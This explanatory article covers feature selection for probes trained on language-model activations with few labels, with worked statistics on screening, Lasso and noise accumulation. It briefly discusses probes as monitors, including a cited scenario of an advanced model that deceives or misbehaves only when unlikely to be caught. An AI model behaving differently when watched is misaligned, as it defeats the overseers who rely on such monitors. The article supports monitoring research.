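# Feature selection for probes on neural network activations with few labelled samples

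## Probes, hidden units and scarce labels

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input or output, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a chatbot's answer is wrong. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. Feature selection means choosing a few of the thousands of activation values for the probe and ignoring the rest. Researchers use it mostly when they have few labelled examples. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, trained classifiers to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They gave the usual reason for selecting features before training. A hidden layer of the model LLaMA2-7B produces 4,096 numbers for every token of text, and with limited training samples, that many inputs may keep the classifier from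 finding the useful signal.

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied networks that classify images. It compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which measure it without changing it. Language researchers then adopted the method. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review (Belinkov, 2021), still defines probing as predicting linguistic properties, but the range has since widened. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists probes for sentiment, hallucination, truthfulness, refusal and answer accuracy. Some probes are in commercial use, such as those Google DeepMind runs in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).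 Probes are attractive there because the model already computes its activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

### From text to an activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately. Both take a running total as their input and add their output back to it. The running total is the residual stream, also called the hidden state. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the MLP's contribution at layer ℓ, leaving attention aside, in a form that simplifies to

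h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + W_out · a(ℓ) + b_out, where a(ℓ) = σ(W_in · norm(h(ℓ−1)) + b_in).

Here h is the residual stream at one token, the W's and b's are learned weights, norm rescales the vector, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. A probe can read h, or it can read a, whose entries are the MLP neurons. One coordinate of either vector is a unit. (The literature also says neuron, node or feature, often without much care about which vector the coordinate comes from.)

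The choice between h and a matters more for feature selection than for ordinary probing. Gurnee and colleagues argue that individual MLP neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own because σ acts on one coordinate at a time. This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, because one could rotate its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have essentially the same network. A property might therefore lie along a direction that mixes thousands of units, none of which stands out. That wouldn't hinder a probe that uses every unit, but it would be a problem for one limited to ten.

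The residual stream typically has 4,096 units per layer in a model of about seven billion parameters. LLaMA2-7B has that width, and so does the 7B model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models. The 32B model in that report has 5,120. The larger Llama 3.1 models reach 8,192 (70B) and 16,384 (405B), according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). MLP neurons are more numerous, and researchers often pool them across all layers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict false answers in Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small Google model with 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons each, which gave them 348,160 candidates.

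A model produces activations for each token, but the probe usually needs one vector for the whole text. One common choice is to use the last token, since attention can carry information to it from everything before it. Liu and colleagues took the vectors for the last token of the question and the last token of the answer from the 16th layer of LLaMA2-7B, joined them and added 20 summary statistics about the model's output probabilities, which gave 8,212 inputs per example. The other common choice is to average over tokens. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they probed for the language of a document, and they point out that averaging makes a unit that responds to French nouns and a unit that responds to French verbs both look like units for French. In a long prompt, averaging can also dilute a short harmful passage, which is one reason Kramár and colleagues tried taking a maximum over tokens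 instead.

Cavus and colleagues instead computed each MLP neuron's normalised contribution to the residual stream, once over the answer tokens and once over the remaining tokens, and combined these scores into one vector per example. Each column of their data is therefore a contribution score for an identifiable neuron rather than a raw activation.

### The data as a matrix, and the probe

Stacking the vectors gives a matrix X with n rows, one per labelled example, and d columns, one per unit. The labels form a list y of n entries, each 0 or 1. Four hundred graded answers from a 7B model give a 400 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 1.6 million measurements but only 400 labels. The study of Gemma 3 4B had even more units per example. It started from 2,000 questions per dataset, so even if every question had yielded a usable example, there would have been about 174 neurons per example.

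A linear probe gives each unit a weight and adds up. For an example with activation vector x, the score is s = w·x + b, where w holds the d weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the standard way to train such a probe, turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + α‖w‖².

The first term is large when the probe assigns low probability to the observed labels. The second, the L2 penalty, is a constant α times the sum of squared weights, and it discourages large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to the hidden state of a sentence's last token and tunes α on a separate development set. A linear probe that uses all d units is called dense, and one with at most k nonzero weights is called k-sparse. Linear probes are the default and the easiest to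 reason about, but probes can also be nonlinear. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees.

### Judging a probe

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training examples is almost uninformative. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, and that its measurements would then be "entirely meaningless". Researchers therefore report performance on a test set held out from training. If they also need to choose settings, such as α or the number of units to keep, they use a separate validation set.

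When labels are scarce, holding examples back for testing leaves even fewer for training. Cross-validation is the usual compromise. The researcher divides the 400 examples into, say, five folds of 80, trains a probe on four folds and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. Every example then gets a score from a probe that did not train on it, and each probe still trains on 320 examples.

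AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common measure in this literature. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a test set has four wrong answers and six right ones, and the probe should score wrong answers higher. There are 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the wrong answer scores higher in 18 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

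AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it doesn't require a cut-off. A deployed monitor does need one, and Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on validation data. AUROC is also less misleading than accuracy when the classes are imbalanced. If 10 of 1,760 examples are positive, a classifier that always outputs "negative" is right 99.4 per cent of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is still unreliable when the test set has few positives, because with only three, for example, it depends on where those three happen to rank.

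Gurnee and colleagues instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that the probe flags). Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a cut-off and changes with the proportion of positives, so an F1 from one experiment is not comparable with an AUROC from another.

### Why labels run short

Some properties take almost no effort to label. Gurnee and colleagues had 28,084 text sequences for their probes of natural language because the parliamentary proceedings they used come already sorted by language. Labelling whether an answer is correct is harder because someone has to supply the correct answer. Trivia datasets include reference answers, so a script can do the grading. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct when its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3 on a standard scale, which is easy to compute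 but somewhat crude. Where no reference answer exists, a person has to read and judge each response, and in medicine or law that person is an expert whose time is expensive. Liu and colleagues name the reliance on labelled data as a limitation of their method.

Stricter grading leaves even fewer labelled samples. Cavus and colleagues had the model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The remaining labels are cleaner, but they exclude questions the model answers correctly only some of the time.

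More money does not fix a shortage of labels when the behaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer who wants to detect deception or some other misbehaviour in an advanced model. The developer would have many ordinary transcripts but perhaps only one to three confirmed cases of the misbehaviour. Training may have made it uncommon, or the model may misbehave only when it is unlikely to get caught. They simulate this shortage with tasks where positives are easy to find. For spam detection they pair as few as one to ten spam messages with 1,750 ordinary emails, and for honesty they use 340 negatives. In their main experiments they set aside no validation examples, reasoning that someone with so few positives could not spare any.

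The sample size n overstates how much data there is on positive examples. The matrix has up to 1,760 rows, but at most ten of them are positive. A single odd message can considerably change a unit's average activation over ten spam messages. With 4,096 units, some will have averages on spam that look different from their averages on ordinary mail purely by chance.

### Filters, embedded methods and wrappers

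The problem of having far more features than labelled samples is older than language models. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) used as one of their main examples the task of distinguishing cancer patients from healthy people by gene activity, typically with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 genes. They grouped selection methods by the role the classifier plays in choosing features, and this grouping is still standard.

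A filter scores each column of X from the data alone, without using a classifier, and keeps the top k columns for training the probe. Pearson correlation with the label and mutual information with the label, two of the rankings that matter most for probes, are filters. So is ranking by mean difference, the gap between a unit's average activation in the two classes. All three score one unit at a time, which is also known as screening. Other filters, which *An Ensemble Approach toward Automated Variable Selection for Network Anomaly Detection* (2019) calls multivariate, assess groups of variables together. Screening takes little compute, only d scores and one sort, but it doesn't account for overlap between units. If fifty units carry the same signal, all fifty get the same high score, and they can crowd out a unit that would have added something new.

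An embedded method selects units while it fits the probe. Its training objective includes a term that pushes weights to zero, and the selected units are those whose weights stay nonzero. Lasso, the third ranking, is an embedded method. These methods fit all the units together, so each unit's weight depends on which others are present, and a unit that correlates strongly with the label may get no weight because a near-copy was selected instead.

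Wrappers treat the classifier as a black box and search over subsets of units, training on each subset and measuring performance on held-out data. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 units from 4,096, so an exhaustive search is infeasible and practical wrappers are greedy. Forward selection starts with no units and adds the one that helps most at each step. Choosing 10 units out of 4,096 this way takes 40,915 training runs, or five times that with five-fold cross-validation. Recursive elimination, which *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (2024) also classifies as a wrapper, starts with all the units and discards the weakest in rounds. When labels are scarce, computing time is probably a smaller problem than the number of examples wrappers need. Guyon and Elisseeff note that the number of examples needed for a simple ranking may grow only with the logarithm of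 the number of irrelevant variables, whereas for wrapper searches it grows as a power of that number. This is a strong argument for ranking when there are hundreds of examples and thousands of mostly irrelevant units.

The boundaries between types of feature selection are looser in practice than in textbooks. Gurnee and colleagues first narrow the candidates by mean difference, a filter, and then search the remaining neurons more carefully. Cavus and colleagues fit a logistic regression with the Lasso's L1 penalty and keep every neuron with a nonzero weight, so the same model selects the neurons and makes the predictions. Liu and colleagues instead fit a Lasso, rank the units by the absolute size of their coefficients, and give the top 100 to a random forest along with units from the two filter rankings. Used this way, Lasso is one more ranking method, because its coefficients were fitted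 to work together in a linear model and the forest receives the units without them.

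## Why a probe on fewer units can do better

A dense probe can fit a few hundred training labels perfectly and still do badly on new examples. Its performance on new examples depends largely on the total error in its many estimated weights. Dropping units removes some of that error, along with any signal those units carried.

### Why a dense probe always fits its training data

Suppose there are n points in d dimensions and each gets a label of 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and a linear probe can reproduce some of them without error. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many. If the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane and so on, the count doesn't depend on where they are:

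C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ].

(Cover's version is for planes through the origin. The constant b in a probe amounts to one extra dimension, which this formula includes.)

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* that adds the points one at a time. Every labelling that a plane separates extends to the new point in at least one way, because the point falls on some side of the plane. It extends in both ways if some separating plane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a point removes one dimension, so there are C(n, d−1) labellings of this kind. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

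When n is at most d+1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ and a linear probe can fit every labelling. In a plane, it can fit all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels. With 4,096 units, a probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, even random ones. With 8,194 examples, it can still fit half of all labellings, which is why Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per weight.

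Perfect accuracy on 400 training answers is therefore not evidence that the units carry information. But if ten units are chosen without looking at the labels, the chance that they perfectly separate 100 randomly labelled examples is about 3 in 10¹⁷. This doesn't hold if the labels are used to choose the units, because there are so many subsets of ten units from 4,096 that about 10¹³ of them would separate the random labels perfectly.

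Cover also considered new points, and called one ambiguous if some of the planes that fit the training data perfectly put it in one class and others put it in the other. When n is no larger than d, every new point is ambiguous. With three examples per unit, or over 12,000 labels for a 7B model's hidden state, about half of new points are still ambiguous. But Cover assumed random labels and didn't account for training methods that place the plane midway between the classes. Real classes tend to cluster, and a training method picks one of the many planes that fit, often a reasonable one. So a dense probe with fewer labels than units may still do well on new examples.

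### Noise accumulation

In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan (2008) studied why a classifier that uses every feature can do badly, using one simple enough to have an explicit error formula. In one version of their setup, there are 4,096 independent units, each with variance 1 within a class, and 100 labelled examples, 50 per class. Each unit's weight is its mean difference between the classes in the training data, and the threshold, midway between the classes, is known. The true class means differ by 0.8 on 20 of the units and are equal on the other 4,076.

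Each estimated difference has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, so it is typically off by about 0.2. An error of that size barely matters for a unit whose true difference is 0.8. But it also gives the 4,076 useless units nonzero weights, and each one adds irrelevant variation to the score of a new example.

Let m be the number of units in use and S the sum of their squared true differences, here 20 × 0.64 = 12.8. A new example's score lies on average S/2 to the correct side of the threshold, and its standard deviation is roughly √(S + 4m/n). The accuracy is therefore about

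Φ( S / (2√(S + 4m/n)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With all 4,096 units the noise term 4m/n is 164, the ratio is 6.4/13.3 = 0.48, and accuracy is 68 per cent. With only the 20 true units the noise term is 0.8, the ratio is 6.4/3.7 = 1.74, and accuracy is 96 per cent. The dense probe would need about 20,000 labelled examples to match that.

*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes the same trade-off. The signal stops growing once the useful features are included, but the penalty for using all features grows with the square root of their number. Statisticians call this noise accumulation, and it can occur even when no single weight is badly wrong.

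In practice, the researcher doesn't know which 20 units are informative, so she has to pick units by their estimated differences. Keeping the 100 units with the largest estimated differences gives her, on average, 19 informative units and 81 useless ones, and accuracy is about 85 per cent. These 81 lower accuracy more than 81 useless units drawn at random would, because they were selected for their unusually large estimation errors, which the probe then uses as weights. Keeping only the top 20 gives about 92 per cent, even though it leaves out about five of the informative units.

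All of this assumed that a few units carry strong signal. The table below keeps the total signal S at 12.8 and divides it evenly among more and more units. The percentages come from the same calculation.

| Units with signal | True difference in each | Accuracy, all 4,096 units | Accuracy, only the units with signal | Accuracy, 100 best-scoring units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 68% | 96% | 85% |
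| 100 | 0.36 | 68% | 94% | 70% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 68% | 92% | 64% |
| 4,096 | 0.056 | 68% | 68% | 57% |

The dense probe gets 68 per cent in every row because its accuracy depends only on the total signal. Selection goes from a large gain to a clear loss as the signal is spread over more units, and breaks even at around 100. In the row with 200 units, a probe on exactly those units would still reach 92 per cent, but finding them is difficult because a true difference of 0.25 hardly stands out from errors of 0.2. Selecting more units doesn't help in that row either, since keeping the best 500 or 1,000 gives about 67 or 68 per cent, no better than keeping them all.

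The formula also shows when one more unit is worth having. Adding a unit with true difference δ to the m already in use raises accuracy if

δ² > (4/n) × S / (S + 8m/n).

When the units already in use have strong signal, the second factor is near 1, and a new unit is worth adding only if its true difference is at least about 2/√n, the typical error of its own estimate. After the 20 strong units, for example, this threshold is 0.19. When the signal is evenly spread, the second factor is small and the threshold falls to 0.04, so every unit with a difference of 0.056 is worth adding. Selection helps only when the signal is concentrated in few enough units, and is strong enough in each, that they can be identified from the available labels.

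Real units are correlated and unequally noisy, so these percentages don't apply to actual probes. Fan and Fan's simulation was somewhat more realistic. It had 4,500 features with mildly correlated noise, about 90 of which carried signal (mostly weak), and 30 training examples per class. Using all the features gave an error rate of 25.2 per cent. Ranking them by the t-statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its estimated standard error, and keeping only the top-ranked ones reduced the error rate to 1.3 per cent. That figure is slightly optimistic because the number of features kept was the one that did best on the test examples. When a formula chose the number from the training data alone, it kept about 30 features on average and the error rate was 1.5 per cent.

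They also tried leukaemia data with 7,129 genes and 38 training patients. Their method kept 11 genes and misclassified one of 34 test patients. The version without selection did much worse over repeated random splits of the data. Such gene data is a favourable case for selection, though, since a few genes may well differ strongly between two types of leukaemia.

*Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* (2008) considers unfavourable cases, where useful features are rare and individually weak, and features far outnumber examples. Keeping only the features above a well-chosen cut-off allows successful classification up to a sharp boundary, beyond which the useful features are so rare and weak that even the ideal cut-off must fail. The choice of cut-off matters near this boundary, because the common statistical approach of limiting the share of useless features among those kept succeeds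 in a substantially smaller range of cases than the ideal cut-off.

### How many labels the irrelevant units cost

Mean differences are a crude way to set weights, and a better training method might handle useless units by itself. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compared the Lasso's L1 penalty with the L2 penalty in logistic regression.

Ng's result for L1 is an upper bound on the number of labels needed. It assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that every input lies between −1 and 1, and that some good probe uses only r of the d inputs, with no weight larger than K. It also assumes that the strength of the penalty is chosen on held-out data. The number of labels sufficient to get within ε of that probe's expected loss then grows as log d times a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε and a few other quantities. Going from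 the 4,096 units of one hidden state to the 348,160 MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B multiplies d by 85 but log d by only 1.5. Ng doesn't work out the polynomial, so a researcher can't use the theorem to determine whether 400 labels are enough. The bound is also weak if r is large.

His result for L2 covers the much wider class of rotation-invariant methods, whose predictions stay the same when all the data, both training and test, is rotated. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation-invariant because a rotation preserves both the scores and the sum of squared weights. Most support vector machines and neural networks trained in the usual way are also rotation-invariant. L1 logistic regression is not, and neither are decision trees that split on one input at a time, such as those in the random forest that Liu and colleagues trained to detect wrong answers.

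Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant method there is a problem where the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, but the method needs a number of labels proportional to d. Statisticians already knew that for some distribution of inputs and some direction, learning to separate the classes along that direction takes on the order of d examples. Rotating this problem until the direction lines up with the first input makes the label depend on that input alone. A rotation-invariant method makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it needs just as many examples.

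The theorem guarantees only that one bad distribution exists for each method, and a language model's activations need not resemble it. But Ng's experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. He drew inputs from a normal distribution, made one of them relevant, and trained on 100 examples while raising the number of inputs to 1,000. The L1 method's error stayed low, while the L2 method's rapidly approached 50 per cent. The L1 method also did better with three relevant inputs, and with relevance that halved from each input to the next.

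In all these experiments, the signal lay along a few of the axes. A random rotation of the inputs would not change the L2 results, but it would spread each relevant input across all the rotated inputs, so the sparse probe that Ng's upper bound relies on would no longer exist.

### Is the signal in single units?

In interpretability research, a privileged basis is a set of axes that something about the network makes special, as the nonlinearity does for MLP neurons. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that single neurons are meaningful, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether they are.

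They used Pythia-1B, a language model with 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, and 21 compound words such as "social security". The task was to tell the compound apart from text where only one of its two words appeared. For layers 1 to 4 they took the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference, trained a probe on each one alone, and recorded the F1 of the best 50. Then they multiplied the activations by a random matrix of the same size, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons, and repeated the procedure. They did this with five random matrices. (The matrices had independent Gaussian entries, so they were not strictly rotations, but they scramble the axes in much the same way.)

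The real neurons predicted the compounds better than the random mixtures. Usually one to five neurons scored higher than the rest, and the others in the top 50 still did well. Probes on several neurons also generally had a lower loss than probes on the same number of mixtures. Adding neurons lowered the loss steadily until it levelled off. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the advantage of real neurons because the task was easy. The test is fairly direct evidence that selecting MLP neurons makes sense for this kind of property, but it covers only four early layers of one small model.

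Even there, a neuron rarely represents only one property. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it means that neurons must, on average, respond to several unrelated properties. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, so the signal is still concentrated enough for a probe to need only these three units. Some broader properties, such as whether a text is in French, appeared to have a nearly dedicated neuron.

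Falsehood was different in that probes on a few neurons detected it poorly. Gurnee and colleagues had expected to find a neuron for it, but when they trained probes on a dataset of true and false factual statements, accuracy kept rising as they added neurons, until it reached 90 per cent at about 1,024 neurons in the best layer. They describe narrowing each layer to its top 1,024 neurons before training any probe, so accuracy might have kept rising with more. They suspect that the probe was detecting something like confusion at an unexpected statement, rather than falsehood itself. Either way, the result matters for anyone who wants to detect wrong answers from a few units, because it resembles the bottom rows of the table more than the top one.

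The axes of the residual stream should in theory be arbitrary, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that in practice they are not. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In a model with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories, the special axes disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

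Researchers still disagree about how special the axes are. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models, up to the 70-million-parameter Pythia, that had the same architecture but different random starting points. It found that, to a first approximation, their residual streams differed by a completely random rotation. If that is right, a property that lay along one axis in one model would be spread over many axes in the next, and there would be little reason to expect single-unit signal in any of them. But *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar patterns of response recurring along single coordinates in independently trained models. The two results may be compatible, because a rotation that is only approximately random leaves room for some weaker regularity. Even a privileged axis may not be useful to a probe, because it need not respond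 to only one thing, as *Partially canonical axes* notes.

Selecting units is therefore better justified for MLP neurons than for the hidden state, although many researchers, including Liu and colleagues, select from the hidden state.

### L2 penalties and principal components

A researcher who doubts that single units carry the signal can restrain the probe in other ways. The simplest is to keep every unit and strengthen the L2 penalty. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, the weights of a logistic regression end up proportional to the mean differences. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which side of the threshold an example falls on, so a heavily penalised dense probe would get the same 68 per cent in the worked example.

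The L2 penalty is more useful when units are correlated, as they are in real networks. Most of the variation in the activations then lies along a few directions, and the penalty shrinks the weights most along the directions where the activations vary least, so a dense probe with 4,096 weights can behave as if it had far fewer. This works equally well whether or not the signal lies along the axes, and it doesn't require choosing which units to discard.

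Principal component analysis (PCA) is a cruder version of the same idea. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The researcher keeps the first 50 directions, say, and trains the probe on the activations' coordinates along them. Fan and Fan argue that a linear projection is likely to classify poorly unless it puts most of its weight on a few features, because noise also accumulates when the projection is estimated. In their simulation, projecting the data onto a random direction gave an error of 49.9 per cent. Ng counts PCA followed by any classifier as rotation-invariant (provided nobody rescales the inputs first), so his lower bound applies to it as well.

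Both objections are weaker for language models than they were for gene data, because PCA needs no labels. Confirmed wrong answers may be scarce, but researchers can usually run the model on thousands of unlabelled prompts. In the worked example, the gap between the classes makes the activations vary about four times as much along the line joining the two class means as in any other direction. With 10,000 unlabelled examples, half from each class, standard theory predicts that the first principal component lies close enough to that line to give about 95 per cent accuracy. Labels are needed only to tell which end of the component corresponds to which class. This accuracy is nearly as high as that of a probe on the true 20 units, and it holds even if the signal is spread over all 4,096 units.

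The example favours PCA, however, because only the class and the noise vary. In a real model, the topic, length and format of a text probably account for much more of the variation than whether an answer is correct. If one class is rare, the difference between the classes accounts for even less. The direction that separates the classes could then fall well outside the first 50 components, and PCA, which does not use labels, would discard it.

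## Ranking units by correlation with the label

Unlike PCA, correlation screening uses the labels. It computes each unit's Pearson correlation with the label and keeps the k units whose correlations are furthest from zero. For unit j, whose activation on example i is xᵢⱼ,

rⱼ = Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where the sums run over the n examples and a bar marks an average. Here are two made-up units on eight graded answers, with label 1 for a wrong answer.

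| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit B | 60 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Unit A's activations average 3, so their deviations from the mean are 0, 2, 1, 1, −2, 0, −1 and −1. The label's deviations are 0.5 for wrong answers and −0.5 for right ones. The products of the paired deviations sum to 4, and the squared deviations sum to 12 for the unit and 2 for the label, so r = 4/√(12 × 2) = 0.82. The same steps give 0.30 for unit B.

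Correlations in real models are usually smaller than unit A's. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, ranked the MLP neurons of a model with 1.8 billion parameters by absolute correlation with various labels. For one label, which marked a type of misleading word overlap between two sentences, most neurons had correlations near zero and the cut-off for the top ten was 0.43. (With few labels and thousands of units, the largest correlation can be sizeable by chance alone.)

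### The same ranking under three names

With a 0/1 label the formula becomes simpler. Let D be the unit's mean difference, s its standard deviation over all n examples, and q the share of examples labelled 1. The unit's deviations sum to zero, so the numerator is just the sum of its deviations over the examples labelled 1, which works out to nq(1−q)D. The denominator is ns√(q(1−q)). Hence

r = (D/s) × √(q(1−q)).

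For unit A, D is 2, s is 1.22 and the last factor is 0.5, so the correlation is again 0.82. The last factor is the same for every unit, so it can't change the ranking. But it falls from 0.5 when the classes are the same size to 0.075 when 10 of 1,760 examples are positive, which makes correlations from differently balanced datasets hard to compare.

The two-sample t-statistic, D over its standard error, depends on the variance within each class. The unit's total variance s² is the within-class variance plus q(1−q)D², and r² is the second part's share of the total. It follows that

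t = r√(n−2) / √(1−r²),

and the one-way F-statistic for two classes is t². Unit A has t = 3.46 and F = 12, and unit B has t = 0.77 and F = 0.6. Since |t| and F both rise whenever |r| rises, all three give exactly the same ranking. This assumes the standard t-test, which pools the variance of the two classes. The version that estimates each class's variance separately can order units differently when the classes are unequal in size.

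Papers that report different statistics may therefore use the same ranking. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the F-statistic to choose inputs for a classifier that predicts from the prompt whether a model will answer correctly. Ranking units by correlation with the label would have chosen the same ones.

### Raw mean differences favour units of large scale

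Ranking by the mean difference D alone can give a different order from ranking by correlation. Unit B has a mean difference of 10 and unit A only 2, so B comes first, even though its values for right and wrong answers overlap almost completely. Dividing by s corrects this. If a researcher first standardises every unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the two rankings are the same.

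Ranking by raw mean differences is still common. Like Gurnee and colleagues, Tyagi and Heimersheim use it, here to choose among the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses activations as many rarely active coordinates. They acknowledge that this may favour latents that have large activations but discriminate poorly. They kept 1,024 latents, and earlier work they cite found that normalising helps only when fewer than about 32 are kept. That makes sense, because a longer list can include the latents that discriminate well even if those with large activations rank above them.

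Dong and colleagues also used raw mean differences to find neurons to adjust while the model reasons. They kept only neurons whose average activation had opposite signs for correct and incorrect reasoning. This filter removes units with a large constant offset, but it would also remove a unit that averages 5 in one class and 1 in the other.

Dividing by s has a drawback of its own when positives are very rare. Suppose there are 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, and a neuron is active on only one example, a positive. Its correlation with the label is 0.32. A unit whose class means lie two standard deviations apart would be an excellent detector, but its correlation is only 0.15, so correlation screening would rank it below the neuron that fired once. Scoring each unit by AUROC avoids this, since the first neuron gets 0.55 and the second unit 0.92.

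### Units with extremely large activations

Units in a transformer's residual stream can differ enormously in scale. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in LLaMA2-7B reach about 2,000, while the median size is about 0.2. These large activations always occur in the same two of the 4,096 units, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In other models they also occur at other punctuation and at words such as "and". Setting four of these activations to zero ruined the model's performance, but setting them to their average values had almost no effect, so they seem to act as constants that the model relies on.

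Newer models also have these huge activation values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in the Llama and Qwen families, up to Qwen3. One or two early blocks add the values to the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them, so they appear only in the layers in between. The units that carry them spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

An activation that is nearly constant relative to its mean can still vary far more than other activations. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whereas a typical activation has a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 200 examples per class, sampling error alone would shift the difference between class means by about 14 for the largest activation and 0.03 for a typical one. A ranking by raw mean difference would almost certainly put the largest activation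 first, whether or not it carries any information about the label.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) describes another group of large units that could be a concern. In four older models, including GPT-2 and BERT, between one and five units dominated the usual measures of similarity between activation vectors. These units had means far from zero and unusually high variance, and correlated strongly with token position and punctuation. They affected the models' predictions much less than they affected the similarity scores.

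Standardising helps considerably when the problem is that units differ in scale. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) projects hidden states onto a mean difference to identify which of several answers a model recognises as correct. On Gemma-3, this method was right 38.9 per cent of the time with raw activations and 73.5 per cent with standardised ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The method used all units rather than a selected subset, but large units distort both in the same way.

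Scale also matters when training the probe after selection, because a unit with small activations needs a large weight, and an L2 penalty discourages large weights whatever the unit's scale. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardises activations for this reason, using means and standard deviations from the training examples only. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier probing work trained on raw activations.

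Standardising doesn't help when a unit has one extreme value among ordinary ones, because computing r already standardises the values. This could happen if a probe reads the last token and only some texts end in a token with a massive activation. If unit A's value on the eighth answer were 2,000 instead of 2, its correlation would go from 0.82 to −0.38. Clipping, which replaces any value above a limit with the limit, gives 0.33 if the limit is 6. Rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its position in the sorted list before computing r, gives 0.39, compared with 0.83 without the extreme value. Both methods recover the correct sign but not the original strength. *Robust rank correlation based screening* (2010) develops rank correlation as a general replacement for Pearson screening. For a 0/1 label, and apart from ties, ranking units by absolute rank correlation is the same as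 ranking them by how far their individual AUROCs are from 0.5.

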